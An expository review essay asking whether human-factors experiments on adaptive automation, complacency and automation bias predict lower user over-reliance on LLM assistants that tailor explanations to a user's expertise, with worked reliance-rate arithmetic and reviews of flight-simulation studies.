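# Does adaptive automation research predict lower over-reliance on AI assistants that tailor explanations to a user's expertise?

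## What do over-reliance, adaptive automation and tailored explanations mean?

Adaptive automation changes how much of a task it performs during use, taking over more at some moments and handing more back at others. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have tested it mostly in simulated flight and process control. They hoped, among other things, that people who occasionally got a task back would stay alert to the machine's failures. Some assistants built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer in ordinary language, now adapt their explanations to the user. They estimate how much the user knows about a subject and adjust the detail, vocabulary and difficulty of the answer to suit. Whether the older experiments predict anything about these assistants depends on how a few terms are defined, especially over-reliance,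 which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, built an assistant that tailors its replies to the user's expertise, for business software that manages customer data. In their example, a novice who asks "What is a schema" gets an easy-to-follow reply with an example, while an expert gets a short reply dense with jargon. To do this, they vary the model's written instructions, asking for basic explanations, more detail and step-by-step directions for novices, and for deeper domain knowledge, technical terms where these fit, and brevity for experts.

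Suppose both replies contain the same mistake about a schema, which describes the fields a record can have and the kind of data that goes in each. Both include the false claim that renaming a field never affects the reports already built on it. In fact, a report that looks for the old name may no longer find it. A trainee reads a comparison with spreadsheet column headings, followed by numbered steps for renaming, while a data engineer reads two lines of technical language. Each has to decide whether to go ahead. The trainee understands every sentence but knows nothing that would contradict any of them. The engineer probably does know something that contradicts the claim, but she would have to stop and think to notice the mistake, and a brisk, competent-sounding reply gives her little reason to do so.

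The two replies are expertise-tailored explanations, and they depend on expertise inference, the assistant's estimate of how much the user knows. *ExPerT* (2026), for instance, describes a system that estimates expertise from the wording of a query and how the user types it. The estimate can be wrong. The assistant would give the trainee the engineer's two lines if it overestimated the trainee's knowledge, or give the engineer the spreadsheet comparison if it underestimated the engineer's.

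### Complacency and automation bias

Long before chat assistants, psychologists had named two ways people might over-rely on automation, complacency and automation bias. Complacency is monitoring an automated system too little to notice its failures. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, describe it as a decline in monitoring that often follows when a person switches from doing a task by hand to watching a machine do it, particularly when the machine is highly reliable and the person is there as backup. Automation bias is relying on an automated aid's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself.

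Automation bias produces two kinds of error, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with clear examples of both. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map could not.

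An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In the simulation, this meant not pressing the reset button when several gauges went into the red together and no message appeared. The aid gave no message for six such events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for students without any aid. An error of commission happens when a person follows the aid's advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. The aid gave six recommendations that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

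The trainee who renames the field would be making an error of commission. A chat user can also make an error of omission, by not looking for a danger because the assistant didn't warn of it. Researchers first studied complacency and automation bias separately, but the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats them as overlapping, with attention central to both. In its account, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. This fits a cockpit well, but it is less clear how well it fits someone reading a single reply.

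### How much the machine does, and at which stage

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does and how much is left to the person. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) describes a common ten-level scale. At level 1, the person gets no help. At level 4, the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5, it carries out that action if the person approves, and at level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto it. At level 10, the computer decides everything and ignores the person. The chapter's example is a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. The system is at level 4 if it only recommends a manoeuvre and the pilot may ignore it. If it can take control when the pilot fails to act, it is between levels 5 and 8, depending on how much time and information the pilot gets.

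A single number hides what kind of work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree:

- gathering information, as when a system turns a radar sensor to lock on to a target;
- analysing it, as when software projects where the output of an industrial plant is heading;
- deciding, as when a route planner picks a way around bad weather;
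- acting, as when an aircraft lands itself.

How well people recover from an automation failure depends a good deal on which stage of the task was automated. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which thirty people did a changing control task at various levels of automation, with several failures. Automating the last stage, carrying out the chosen option, helped performance most while the automation worked, but it left people worse at recovering when the automation failed.

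### Adaptive and adaptable systems

In the ordinary case the designer fixes the level once and for all. An aircraft autopilot is different, because the pilot can change how much it does at any time, and *What to Automate* (2013) gives it as an example of adaptable automation: automation whose level the operator changes during use. In adaptive automation the system makes the change. (Scerbo's version of the distinction, which Bailey and colleagues follow, lets the user of an adaptive system make changes as well.)

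An adaptive system needs a trigger, an event or measurement that makes it change its level of automation. Bailey and colleagues list the main options. The system can respond to a critical event, such as a particular turn in a mission, regardless of how the operator is coping. It can also measure the operator's performance and respond when it differs from what the designers expected. Another option is a model that predicts what the operator will do from the state of the system and past behaviour. The system can also use bodily signals such as heart rate or the brain's electrical activity. Hybrid systems combine several of these triggers.

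Most research on adaptive systems concerned who does which part of the task. But Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) note that a system can also adapt by changing how much detail it shows, which is at least related to what Li and colleagues' assistant does.

### Counting over-reliance

Over-reliance is a matter of what people do. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. Research on AI advice has turned the pair into two rates:

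over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs shown

under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ right outputs shown

Under-reliance means rejecting a system's output when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, so a person who always does this has over-reliance and under-reliance rates of zero.

Both measures are needed because each is easy to improve alone. Someone who rejects every answer, for example, has no over-reliance. Replacing them with a more convenient measure, such as a trust rating or the share of correct decisions, is also risky. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user accepts or rejects each answer. The user does this once with standard explanations and once, on a comparable set of questions, with tailored ones.

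| | Standard explanations | Tailored explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, out of 7 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Right answers accepted | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 72 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 60% |

Trust went up and so did accuracy, by 12 points. The user also now accepts most of the assistant's mistakes. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If *p* is the share of the assistant's answers that are right, *U* the rate of under-reliance and *O* the rate of over-reliance, then

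accuracy = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*)

With *p* at 0.8, a 20-point fall in *U* adds 16 points of accuracy, while a 20-point rise in *O* removes only 4. If the assistant were right half the time, the same two changes would cancel out. The more accurate the assistant is, the less a given rate of over-reliance lowers the user's accuracy. For example, a user who accepts everything from an assistant that is right 95% of the time scores 95% with an over-reliance of 100%.

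Skitka's results show the same pattern. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They did much better on the 88 events where the aid worked properly (83.03 correct responses against 71.85), but worse on the twelve where it was silent or wrong (about 5.6 against about 11.8, by subtraction). A trust questionnaire would not have revealed this over-reliance, because the students who used the aid underestimated how many events it announced, putting the figure at about 81% on average when it was 94%.

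Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which Raees and Papangelis criticize as a measure because it shows whether the decision was correct but not whether the reliance was appropriate. They also found that researchers who do measure over-reliance disagree about what counts. If a person has already settled on a wrong answer, sees the AI give the same wrong answer, and keeps it, this is over-reliance under the view the review calls traditional. Under a newer view, about as common in the experiments, it doesn't count, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect.

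The choice can change the figure more than tenfold. In the earlier example, the assistant gave twenty wrong answers with tailored explanations. The user might have privately reached the right answer on twelve of those questions and the assistant's wrong answer on eight, then accepted all eight and switched to the assistant's answer on four of the twelve. Over-reliance by the formula above is then 12 out of 20, or 60%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the user at first disagreed with the AI, which gives 4 out of 12, or 33%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) counts only cases where the user was right at first. If our user was also right at first on 60 of the other 80 questions, that rule gives 4 out of 72, or under 6%. So when *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that AI advice misled teams 1.7% of the time, that rate isn't comparable to a 40% from an experiment that used the first formula.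 Even within that study, the rate passed 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

The simple formula divides the number of wrong outputs people accepted by the number they were shown. It counts some mistakes that people would have made anyway, but it doesn't require a record of what they thought beforehand. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, participants answered before seeing the advice, whereas people often ask a chat assistant a question because they have no answer yet.

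Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that accept-or-reject measures suit systems that output a single label but work poorly for conversations with LLMs. A reply can be partly right, and its influence can build up over several turns. The trainee's reply about schemas has a correct definition, a helpful comparison and one false claim about reports. If she learns the definition and never renames a field, it is hard to tell whether she accepted a wrong output. A researcher can get around this by planting one checkable error and seeing whether people act on it, but the exchange will then be simpler than most real ones.

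### What a successful prediction would require

Results about adaptive automation would predict lower over-reliance on tailored explanations only if the two worked through a shared mechanism. Suppose that adaptive automation helps people catch failures, which the flight-simulation experiments set out to test, and that it does so by handing the task back for a while, so that people look at the gauges again. A tailored explanation would then have to prompt similar checking, so that the trainee goes and looks at a report. If the explanation is merely easier to read, the mechanism is missing, even though both systems are called "adaptive". Whether changing an explanation counts as changing the level of automation is also open to dispute.

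The task would also have to be similar. Skitka's students had several jobs to do at once and could check the aid against instruments that were always right. The trainee has one reply to judge, as much time as she likes, and nothing reliable on the screen to check it against. The outcome measured would have to be the same too. The share of automation failures that an operator misses is close to over-reliance as defined above. Adaptive automation experiments often report mental workload and situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next), but neither is close to over-reliance. A system could reduce workload without changing how often the operator accepts errors.

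Jamieson and Skraaning, who study complex process control, write that human factors models have shown little utility in predicting performance in that setting. If theories about levels of automation are hard to extend from simple laboratory tasks to a realistic plant, we need separate evidence before applying them to AI chat assistants.

Bailey and colleagues describe adaptive automation as matching the demands of a task to the operator's available cognitive resources, which change from minute to minute. It is often described instead as "matched to skill", which would make it a close parallel to explanations tailored to expertise. Their brain-based system used an index of engagement, 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta), where each Greek letter is the power of brain waves in one frequency band. The system calculated the index over a 20-second window and updated it every two seconds. A drowsy captain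 and a drowsy student could produce the same reading. Models that use an operator's past behaviour come closer to measuring skill, but a model can predict someone's next move fairly well without estimating how much that person knows.

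## Does adaptive automation help people catch automation failures?

In flight simulations, adaptive automation has helped people catch failures by giving them manual control of a task for ten minutes before automating it again. Most of the evidence comes from research by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues at the Catholic University of America in the early 1990s. Before testing a remedy, they had to show that ordinary automation makes people miss failures.

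### Steady automation and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 people on a personal-computer flight simulation, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) details the first experiment, in which 24 adults aged 19 to 43 completed four half-hour sessions.

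People did three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a window. They also switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and from time to time a pump stopped working for a minute. The third task, which later papers call the engine task, had four temperature and pressure gauges whose pointers normally wobbled around the centre of the scale. A pointer wobbling around another position indicated a malfunction that needed correcting.

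Software did the engine task. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions occurred at unpredictable moments. When the software caught one, a red light came on and the pointer returned to normal within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice and press the right key before the fault cleared by itself. The green light during a malfunction is a wrong output, and a person who doesn't respond has accepted it, which is the same error of omission that Skitka's students made when their aid gave no alert.

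The experimenters varied whether the software's reliability stayed constant. For half the participants, it caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block or 9 of the 16 in every block. For the other half, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. The idea came from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that this view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. On this theory, people would stop checking the constant software but keep checking the variable software.

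The results matched the prediction. The two groups detected failures about equally well in the first block, but in every later block the group with variable software caught significantly more. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block. The overall rate of about 32% that Parasuraman and colleagues later quoted for the experiment must therefore describe the group with constant software. People doing the same task by hand had a detection rate above 75%. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh wrote that the problem began at about 20 minutes.

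Over-reliance was 68% by the formula used earlier. About 25 points of that would probably have occurred without automation, since people working by hand also missed nearly a quarter of malfunctions.

The instructions may also have contributed. The experimenters told everyone that the software was not completely reliable and to catch whatever it missed, but they also told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the engine task was automated. People who neglected the gauges were therefore partly following instructions. Still, people with the variable software had the same instructions and did much better.

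Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues could rule out several other explanations for the gap. Both groups had done the engine task well by hand. They responded equally fast, so neither was trading accuracy for speed. They also did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the group that monitored better wasn't neglecting other work. Among people whose software had constant reliability, monitoring did not differ significantly whether the software missed two malfunctions in a block or seven. That is surprising, since the less reliable software missed nearly half the malfunctions and would seem to need closer watching.

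In the other experiment, the engine task was the only task. People then caught the software's failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability was constant or variable. So in this simulation, steady automation caused complacency only when people also had something else to do. This is the main experimental reason to doubt that the cockpit findings apply to someone who is only reading one reply from an assistant. They might apply better to the data engineer if she glances at the reply between two other jobs.

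### Ten minutes of manual control

If complacency sets in when software does a task for a long time without a break, an obvious remedy is to break up that time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with the same three tasks over three half-hour sessions, or nine ten-minute blocks. The joystick and fuel tasks were manual throughout. What happened to the engine task depended on the group:

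| | Blocks 1–4 | Block 5 | Blocks 6–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based group | Automated | Everyone does it by hand | Automated |
| Performance-based group | Automated | Only poor monitors do it by hand | Automated |
| Non-adaptive control group | Automated | Automated | Automated |

The model in the model-based group was simply an assumption that everyone would be monitoring badly after 40 minutes, based on earlier work showing that people do so after a long stretch of automation. The system therefore gave everyone the task back at that point. In the performance-based group, the system returned the task only to people who had caught too few of the software's failures so far.

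The sample size and detection rates come from a conference version of the work, one of two papers about it that Morrison (1993) collected for the US Navy in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*. Eighteen non-pilots took part, in three groups. The threshold for the performance-based group was 57% of failures caught.

In the first 40 minutes the groups did not differ significantly, and all did badly, catching about 35% of the failures on average. In block 6, just after the manual period, the two adaptive groups caught 60%, while the control group caught roughly 30%. Over-reliance was about 40% in the adaptive groups and 70% in the control group. The difference then shrank over the remaining blocks.

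The two papers in Morrison's collection differ slightly. One gives an average detection rate of about 62% for the adaptive groups after the period of manual control, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 60% in block 6 that declined afterward. Both report that the rate rose considerably and that the benefit was about the same in the two adaptive groups.

That last result is weaker evidence about triggers than it seems. If people were catching about 35% of failures on average, most of the performance-based group were probably catching fewer than 57%, so the system would have treated them the same way as the model-based group. With about six people in each group, the two treatments may have differed for only one or two people.

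### What people received

For ten minutes, people in the adaptive groups lost automated help with the engine task and had to do it by hand on top of the other two. They received no help fitted to their skill, so the experiment doesn't show that tailoring help to people makes them more alert. In the performance-based group, the system took help away from the people who were monitoring worst. An AI assistant that worked this way would stop answering for a while when a user kept accepting its mistakes.

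The threshold measured how many of the software's failures a person caught while the software was running, not their skill at the engine task. In the earlier experiment, people who could spot over 75% of malfunctions by hand caught about 32% of the software's failures. They already had the skill to monitor, so a spell of manual control could plausibly get them to use it again. The data engineer is in a similar position because she knows enough to see the assistant's mistake about schemas. But if the assistant handed the question back to the trainee, she would have to find out what renaming a field does before she could catch a mistake.

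The threshold here was 57% for everyone. Systems that set each person's threshold separately come closer to adapting to lasting differences between people.

The performance-based trigger also relied on information that a real system would lack. Calculating the share of automation failures a person has caught requires a record of every failure. The experimenters had one because they had scripted every malfunction, but a real engine monitor can't record the faults it fails to detect. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) note in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* that the operator of a highly automated system may also act so rarely that there is too little performance to measure. A designer could get around both problems by planting false faults, though this would annoy the crew somewhat.

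### Does the manual spell pay for itself?

Catching more of the software's failures is not the same as correcting more malfunctions, because during the manual spell people lose the software's successes as well. The experimental rates allow a rough calculation. Suppose that people catch 75% of malfunctions by hand, 30% of the software's failures after a long stretch of automation, and 60% of them just after a manual spell. Suppose also that these rates hold for both of the reliabilities in the 1993 work. Out of 16 malfunctions in a block, person and software together would then correct:

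| | Software catches 14 | Software catches 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated block, no manual spell before it | 14.6 | 11.1 |
| Manual block | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Automated block just after a manual spell | 15.2 | 13.2 |

With the less reliable software, the manual block helps even while it lasts, because people do slightly better alone than when supervising the software inattentively. With the more reliable software, the manual block results in 2.6 fewer corrections, and each block after it results in 0.6 more. Making up that loss would take more than four blocks at full benefit, but in the experiment the benefit was shrinking within four.

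As with the AI assistant in the earlier example, the better the system, the less there is to gain from watching it closely. A designer might still accept the drawbacks to keep someone alert in case the system fails altogether. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues simulated such a failure by switching the engine software off for the last 20 minutes of their experiment without changing the green light. People who had worked with constant software improved but never reached the level of those who had worked with variable software.

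### Why would manual control restore monitoring?

Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) thought that researchers knew well enough when complacency occurs and how to prevent it, but had no strong psychological theory of it. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, they simulated human performance under automation with a connectionist model, a network of simple units whose links grow stronger or weaker with experience. The model reproduces four findings: complacency, the effect of variable reliability, the effect of a more complex set of tasks, and the recovery after people get control back for a while.

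In a model of this general kind, people learn complacency without ever having to decide to trust the machine. In the engine task, this would work roughly like this. Block after block, a pointer shifts, the person does nothing, and nothing bad happens, so the connection between seeing a shifted pointer and reaching for a key weakens. During ten minutes of manual control, the person uses that connection up to 16 times, so it is strong again when the software takes over. It then starts to weaken as before, which would explain why the benefit fades.

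A learning account has to give some weight to inconsistency itself, because the number of chances to practise the response can't alone explain the results. People whose software caught 9 of 16 malfunctions in every block had seven chances to respond per block. People with variable software alternated between seven and two, an average of 4.5, yet they were much better monitors.

There are at least three rival explanations, and the experiments bear on each of them.

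On the **renewed attention** account, manual control makes people look at the gauges again, and they keep some of that habit when the software takes over. Their attention then gradually shifts back to the joystick and fuel tasks. This fits well with the fading of the benefit. It also fits the finding that complacency disappeared when people had only the engine task, because nothing else competed for their attention.

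Practice probably explains little of the result. Ten minutes of manual work might make people better at spotting a shifted pointer, but they were already good at that before the automation began, and a newly learned skill shouldn't start to fade within half an hour.

A period of manual control may help by changing how much people trust the automation. Someone who takes over the gauges discovers how often things go wrong, and may conclude that the software needs watching. But people whose software had constant reliability were equally bad at catching its failures whether it missed two malfunctions per block or seven. If they had been adjusting their trust to its record, those with the worse software should have checked more. Langer's version of this explanation fits that result better, since in her theory people stop updating their view of a device that never changes. Manual control might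 then work by interrupting the routine, much as variable reliability does.

One comparison across the experiments seems to favour attention, or at least a sense of responsibility, as the explanation. When the experimenters silently switched off the engine software, people had to catch all 16 malfunctions in a block themselves, as in manual control. Yet those who were used to constant software improved only partly. In the task-allocation experiment, people knew they had to take over the task, and both adaptive groups monitored much better during the manual block than before it. Knowing that no software is monitoring the gauges may matter as much as having something to do there. The two situations differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

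Farrell and Lewandowsky's model shows that a learning account can explain all the main findings at once, which no rival account had done in a precise form. It doesn't show that the rival accounts are wrong, because the findings were already known and an attention account would also predict most of them. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would need one group that watches the gauges for ten minutes without being able to reset them, and another whose members keep the automation but are told truthfully how many failures they have missed. The control group in the 1996 experiment had no interruption, so its results don't show whether people needed to do the task or only needed a reminder that it existed.

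If a reminder is enough to help people catch automation failures, an AI assistant could perhaps include one in an explanation, for instance by telling the engineer which claim to check against her own reports. If people have to do the work themselves, no explanation will have the same effect, however well it suits the reader.

### How well the finding has held up

Morrison's collection includes several follow-up conference papers, one of which compared experienced pilots in a model-based group and a control group. The two groups did equally well before the manual period, but afterwards the model-based group caught significantly more failures. Pilots caught more failures than non-pilots overall, but they too benefited from doing the task manually for a while.

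Another follow-up examined whether repeated returns to manual control could keep the benefit from fading. Non-pilots did the engine task manually in blocks 5 and 8, then continued with automation to block 12. They caught significantly more failures in the automated blocks after the first return than in those before it. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that repeated returns can sustain the benefit for long periods, though the whole experiment took only two hours. They also concluded that the higher the detection rate a designer wants, the more often people will need to take over.

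Returning a task to manual control too often may also hurt performance. In a separate experiment in the collection, the joystick task switched between manual and automated control several times in each 20-minute session, and performance was worse in sessions with more switches. But in two of their four sessions, participants chose when to automate the task, and struggling participants may have done so more often, so the switches did not necessarily cause the worse performance.

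In an earlier study of short cycles from the same laboratory, Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues gave 24 non-pilots ten minutes of manual control, ten minutes with one of the three tasks automated, and ten minutes of manual control again, and repeated this four times. People did better at the remaining tasks while one was automated, at least early on, and no worse when they took it back over. This result, often cited in favour of adaptive automation, concerns how well people do their other work. The software had only small "deviations", such as a slow drift of the target, and no failures to catch. People had to recall the deviations at the end of some blocks, and they recalled about 40% of them.

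A later experiment did measure failure detection, and it complicates the answer. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn described it in a chapter of the conference volume *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1999). Twenty-four pilots aged 21 to 35 flew a simulated hour whose first and last 20 minutes were hard, like take-off and landing, and whose middle 20 minutes were easy, like cruising. The engine display was more realistic, and the software monitoring it occasionally failed.

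The pilots were in three groups of eight. One group had an altitude hold when the work was hard, so they had to track in only one direction with the joystick. They did the engine task by hand for ten minutes when the work was easy. Another group had the altitude hold in the easy phase and did the engine task by hand in the hard phases. The experimenters called this "clumsy" automation, a term for systems that require the most work from pilots when they are busiest. The control group never had the altitude hold or did the engine task by hand.

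Pilots whose automation matched their workload caught significantly more engine failures than the other two groups, and they still caught more in the last 20 minutes, after the software had taken back the engine task. The clumsy group did no better than the control group. So a period of manual control does not always restore monitoring, and people may gain nothing from it if it comes when they are already busy. Attention explains this result more easily than habit alone, because the pilots in the clumsy group also practiced the response.

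The matched group's success is harder to interpret because in the final phase, when the benefit of the manual spell was supposed to persist, these pilots also had the altitude hold. It removed half the joystick work, which left them more attention for the engine display. The experiment didn't include a group that had the manual spell in the easy phase without the altitude hold, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

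Parasuraman took part in all of these failure-detection experiments, which used versions of the same simulator. The samples were small, with 18 people in the central experiment and 8 per group in the later one. Participants were pilots or adults without flying experience, mostly young where ages are given, and nobody followed them for more than a few sessions. The failures were also far more frequent than any airline would tolerate, since even the better software in the original work missed one malfunction in eight. The basic effect was large and appeared in several experiments, which partly offsets the small samples, but it has had less independent testing than its prominence in the literature suggests.

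Later research on adaptive automation often measured outcomes other than failure detection. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, for example, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) measured whether people noticed changes, along with their situation awareness and mental workload. Noticing a change on a display is similar to noticing a failure, but a person can do it without having to overrule the automation. The brain-signal system of Bailey and colleagues responded to engagement, which is at best an indirect sign of how many failures someone would catch.

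More recent studies of automation failures have mostly used automation that stays at one level. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had people control simulated air traffic with either more or less automated help in detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, those with less help resolved it faster. This agrees with the older finding that people respond better when they have been doing more of the work themselves, but the study did not test taking automation away and giving it back. Griffiths and colleagues also asked participants at intervals about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement, to see whether these predict how well a person takes over. They note that research on this is limited, although a system would need such predictions to adapt to an expected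 lapse.

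## Does skill protect against complacency, and has automation been adapted to it?

Skill gives some protection against complacency but doesn't remove it, and researchers have rarely tried to adapt automation to users' skill. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that both naive and expert participants become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They also concluded that automation bias occurs in both novices and experts, that it affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

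These conclusions concern only whether experts are susceptible, so they would still hold if experts accepted far fewer wrong outputs than novices. The pilots in Morrison's collection, for instance, caught more failures than non-pilots but still benefited from a period of manual control.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder that shows how expertise can fail. Pilots had to respond to ice forming on either the wings or the tail. One aid told them which it was, and another also recommended a response. Compared with having no aid, pilots made more correct decisions when the aids were accurate but did worse when the aids were wrong, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

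Manzey and colleagues suggest from their experiments that people can follow wrong advice in several ways. They may not check the information that contradicts it, may see the contradiction and side with the aid anyway, or may look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. Skill should help most when someone has noticed a contradiction and has to decide which source to believe. It does little for someone who never looks, such as the data engineer if she doesn't stop to think about her reports.

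### Meeting failures during training

One kind of training does seem to change how much people check. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments, by Bahner, Manzey and others, in which people supervised a simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested repairs. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants acted on it in one experiment and 75% in the other. If each participant saw one wrong diagnosis, these are over-reliance rates by the formula used earlier.

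In the version of the simulation that Manzey and colleagues used in 2012, the readings that would confirm or contradict a diagnosis stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. An operator can verify most diagnoses with two to four readings, so the clicks show whether someone looked at enough evidence before accepting the aid's answer.

People who acted on the wrong diagnosis had generally been accepting the aid's diagnoses without proper checks. Few made the error after looking at all the information they needed. Seeing the aid fail, for example during training, made people check more.

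That may also be why simple practice doesn't help. Someone who practises 100 times with an aid that is right 98 times sees 98 times that checking was unnecessary. But Manzey and colleagues found in their second 2012 experiment that failures affect users more strongly than good experience does, so a few planted failures might outweigh many successes. This is compatible with the review's conclusion that training can't prevent automation bias, because people who check more can still be misled.

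These participants learned about the aid, not about life-support systems. That distinction matters for assistants that tailor explanations, because expertise inference estimates how well a user knows the subject. The data engineer may have years of experience with databases without ever having caught the assistant in a mistake, while the trainee might have caught one yesterday. On this evidence, the trainee might check more, although she would have more trouble interpreting what she found.

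### What the triggers measure

If skill gives partial protection, a system might give skilled and unskilled people different levels of automation. To do so it would need a trigger that reflects skill. Parasuraman and colleagues, in their 2009 study of uninhabited vehicles, list the same kinds of trigger as Bailey and colleagues and discuss some of their drawbacks. None of them measures lasting skill directly:

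| Trigger | What the system responds to | Why this is not lasting skill |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A moment in the mission, such as a sudden attack that activates all of an aircraft's defences | Every operator gets the same change |
| Performance | Recent accuracy or speed | Workload, effort and fatigue affect it as well as skill |
| Physiology | Signals such as heart rate or brain activity | An expert and a novice can be equally strained |
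| Model of the operator | A prediction of when performance will fall | A model of the typical operator ignores differences between people |
| Hybrid | A combination of the above | It contains skill only if one of its parts does |

Of the measures that automation has been adapted to, performance comes closest to skill. Skilled people usually perform better, so a long enough record of performance would separate experts from novices fairly well. However, adaptive systems tend to use short records because they are designed to respond to current conditions.

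The 2009 experiment shows how unstable a short record of performance can be. Each participant supervised an uninhabited aircraft and a ground vehicle during five-minute missions while answering radio messages and watching a map for icons that moved. After four movements, about halfway through the mission, the software calculated the share the participant had noticed. If it was below 50%, an automated system took over identifying targets from the aircraft.

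If noticing two of the four movements was enough to pass, and each movement was an independent chance to notice, a person who notices half of all movements in the long run would fail 31% of missions, and a person who notices a quarter would pass 26%. The actual results were also unstable. With the easier radio task, three of the 16 participants passed their first mission, but only one passed when they repeated it, so at least two people went from "doesn't need help" to "needs help" within a two-hour session. Nobody passed with the harder radio task, which left participants less attention for the map but didn't make them less skilled at watching it.

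### The nearest attempts to fit automation to a person

Wilson and Russell (2007), in *Performance enhancement in a UAV task using psychophysiologically determined adaptive aiding*, adjusted help to individual ability. Their participants operated simulated uninhabited aircraft, and the system helped them when a neural network estimated from bodily signals that their workload was high. The threshold for high difficulty came from either the individual operator or the group average. Help improved performance more when it used individual thresholds than when it used the group's or was given at random.

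An individual difficulty level is partly a measure of skill, because a more capable operator can handle a harder task before becoming overloaded. Wilson and Russell used this level to decide when to help, and they measured task performance but not how often operators accepted wrong outputs. Their result therefore supports using individual thresholds to manage workload, but it doesn't show whether those thresholds reduce over-reliance.

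Parasuraman and colleagues also measured performance and workload in 2009. Each of their participants worked without automation, with the target-identification system switched on halfway through every mission ("static" automation), and with the same system switched on only after a score below 50%. In the second half of the missions, the averages were:

| | No automation | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
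| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |

Participants also rated their overall workload lowest with adaptive automation, at 23.8 on a 100-point scale, compared with 32.5 for static automation and 42.5 for none. Adaptive and static automation differed significantly on map changes and workload but not on the questions.

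It is hard to see how giving help only to people who needed it could explain the extra 15 points in change detection, which Parasuraman and colleagues credit to the adaptation. The 16 participants each flew four adaptive missions, and in 60 of those 64 missions they scored below the threshold, so the automation came on at about the same point as in the static condition. The results were the same when the analysis left out the participants who had passed. People therefore did much better with "adaptive" automation even when it gave them the same help as static automation at about the same time.

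The experiment didn't measure over-reliance either. Participants were told to monitor the target-identification system's results, but the outcome measures didn't include what share of the system's errors they accepted. A person could watch the map more closely because they had stopped watching the automation.

Gloria Calhoun and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory adapted automation to performance on several tasks at once. Miller (2013), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, describes two of their experiments and details a similar trigger. One person supervised several simulated aircraft, and the system changed how much it helped with analysing images. It timed the person on five kinds of task and compared each time with a normal range, such as 10 to 13 seconds for an image. A slow response added a point to a running total, and a fast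 one subtracted one. Starting from the reset value, three slow responses raised the level of automation and two fast ones lowered it.

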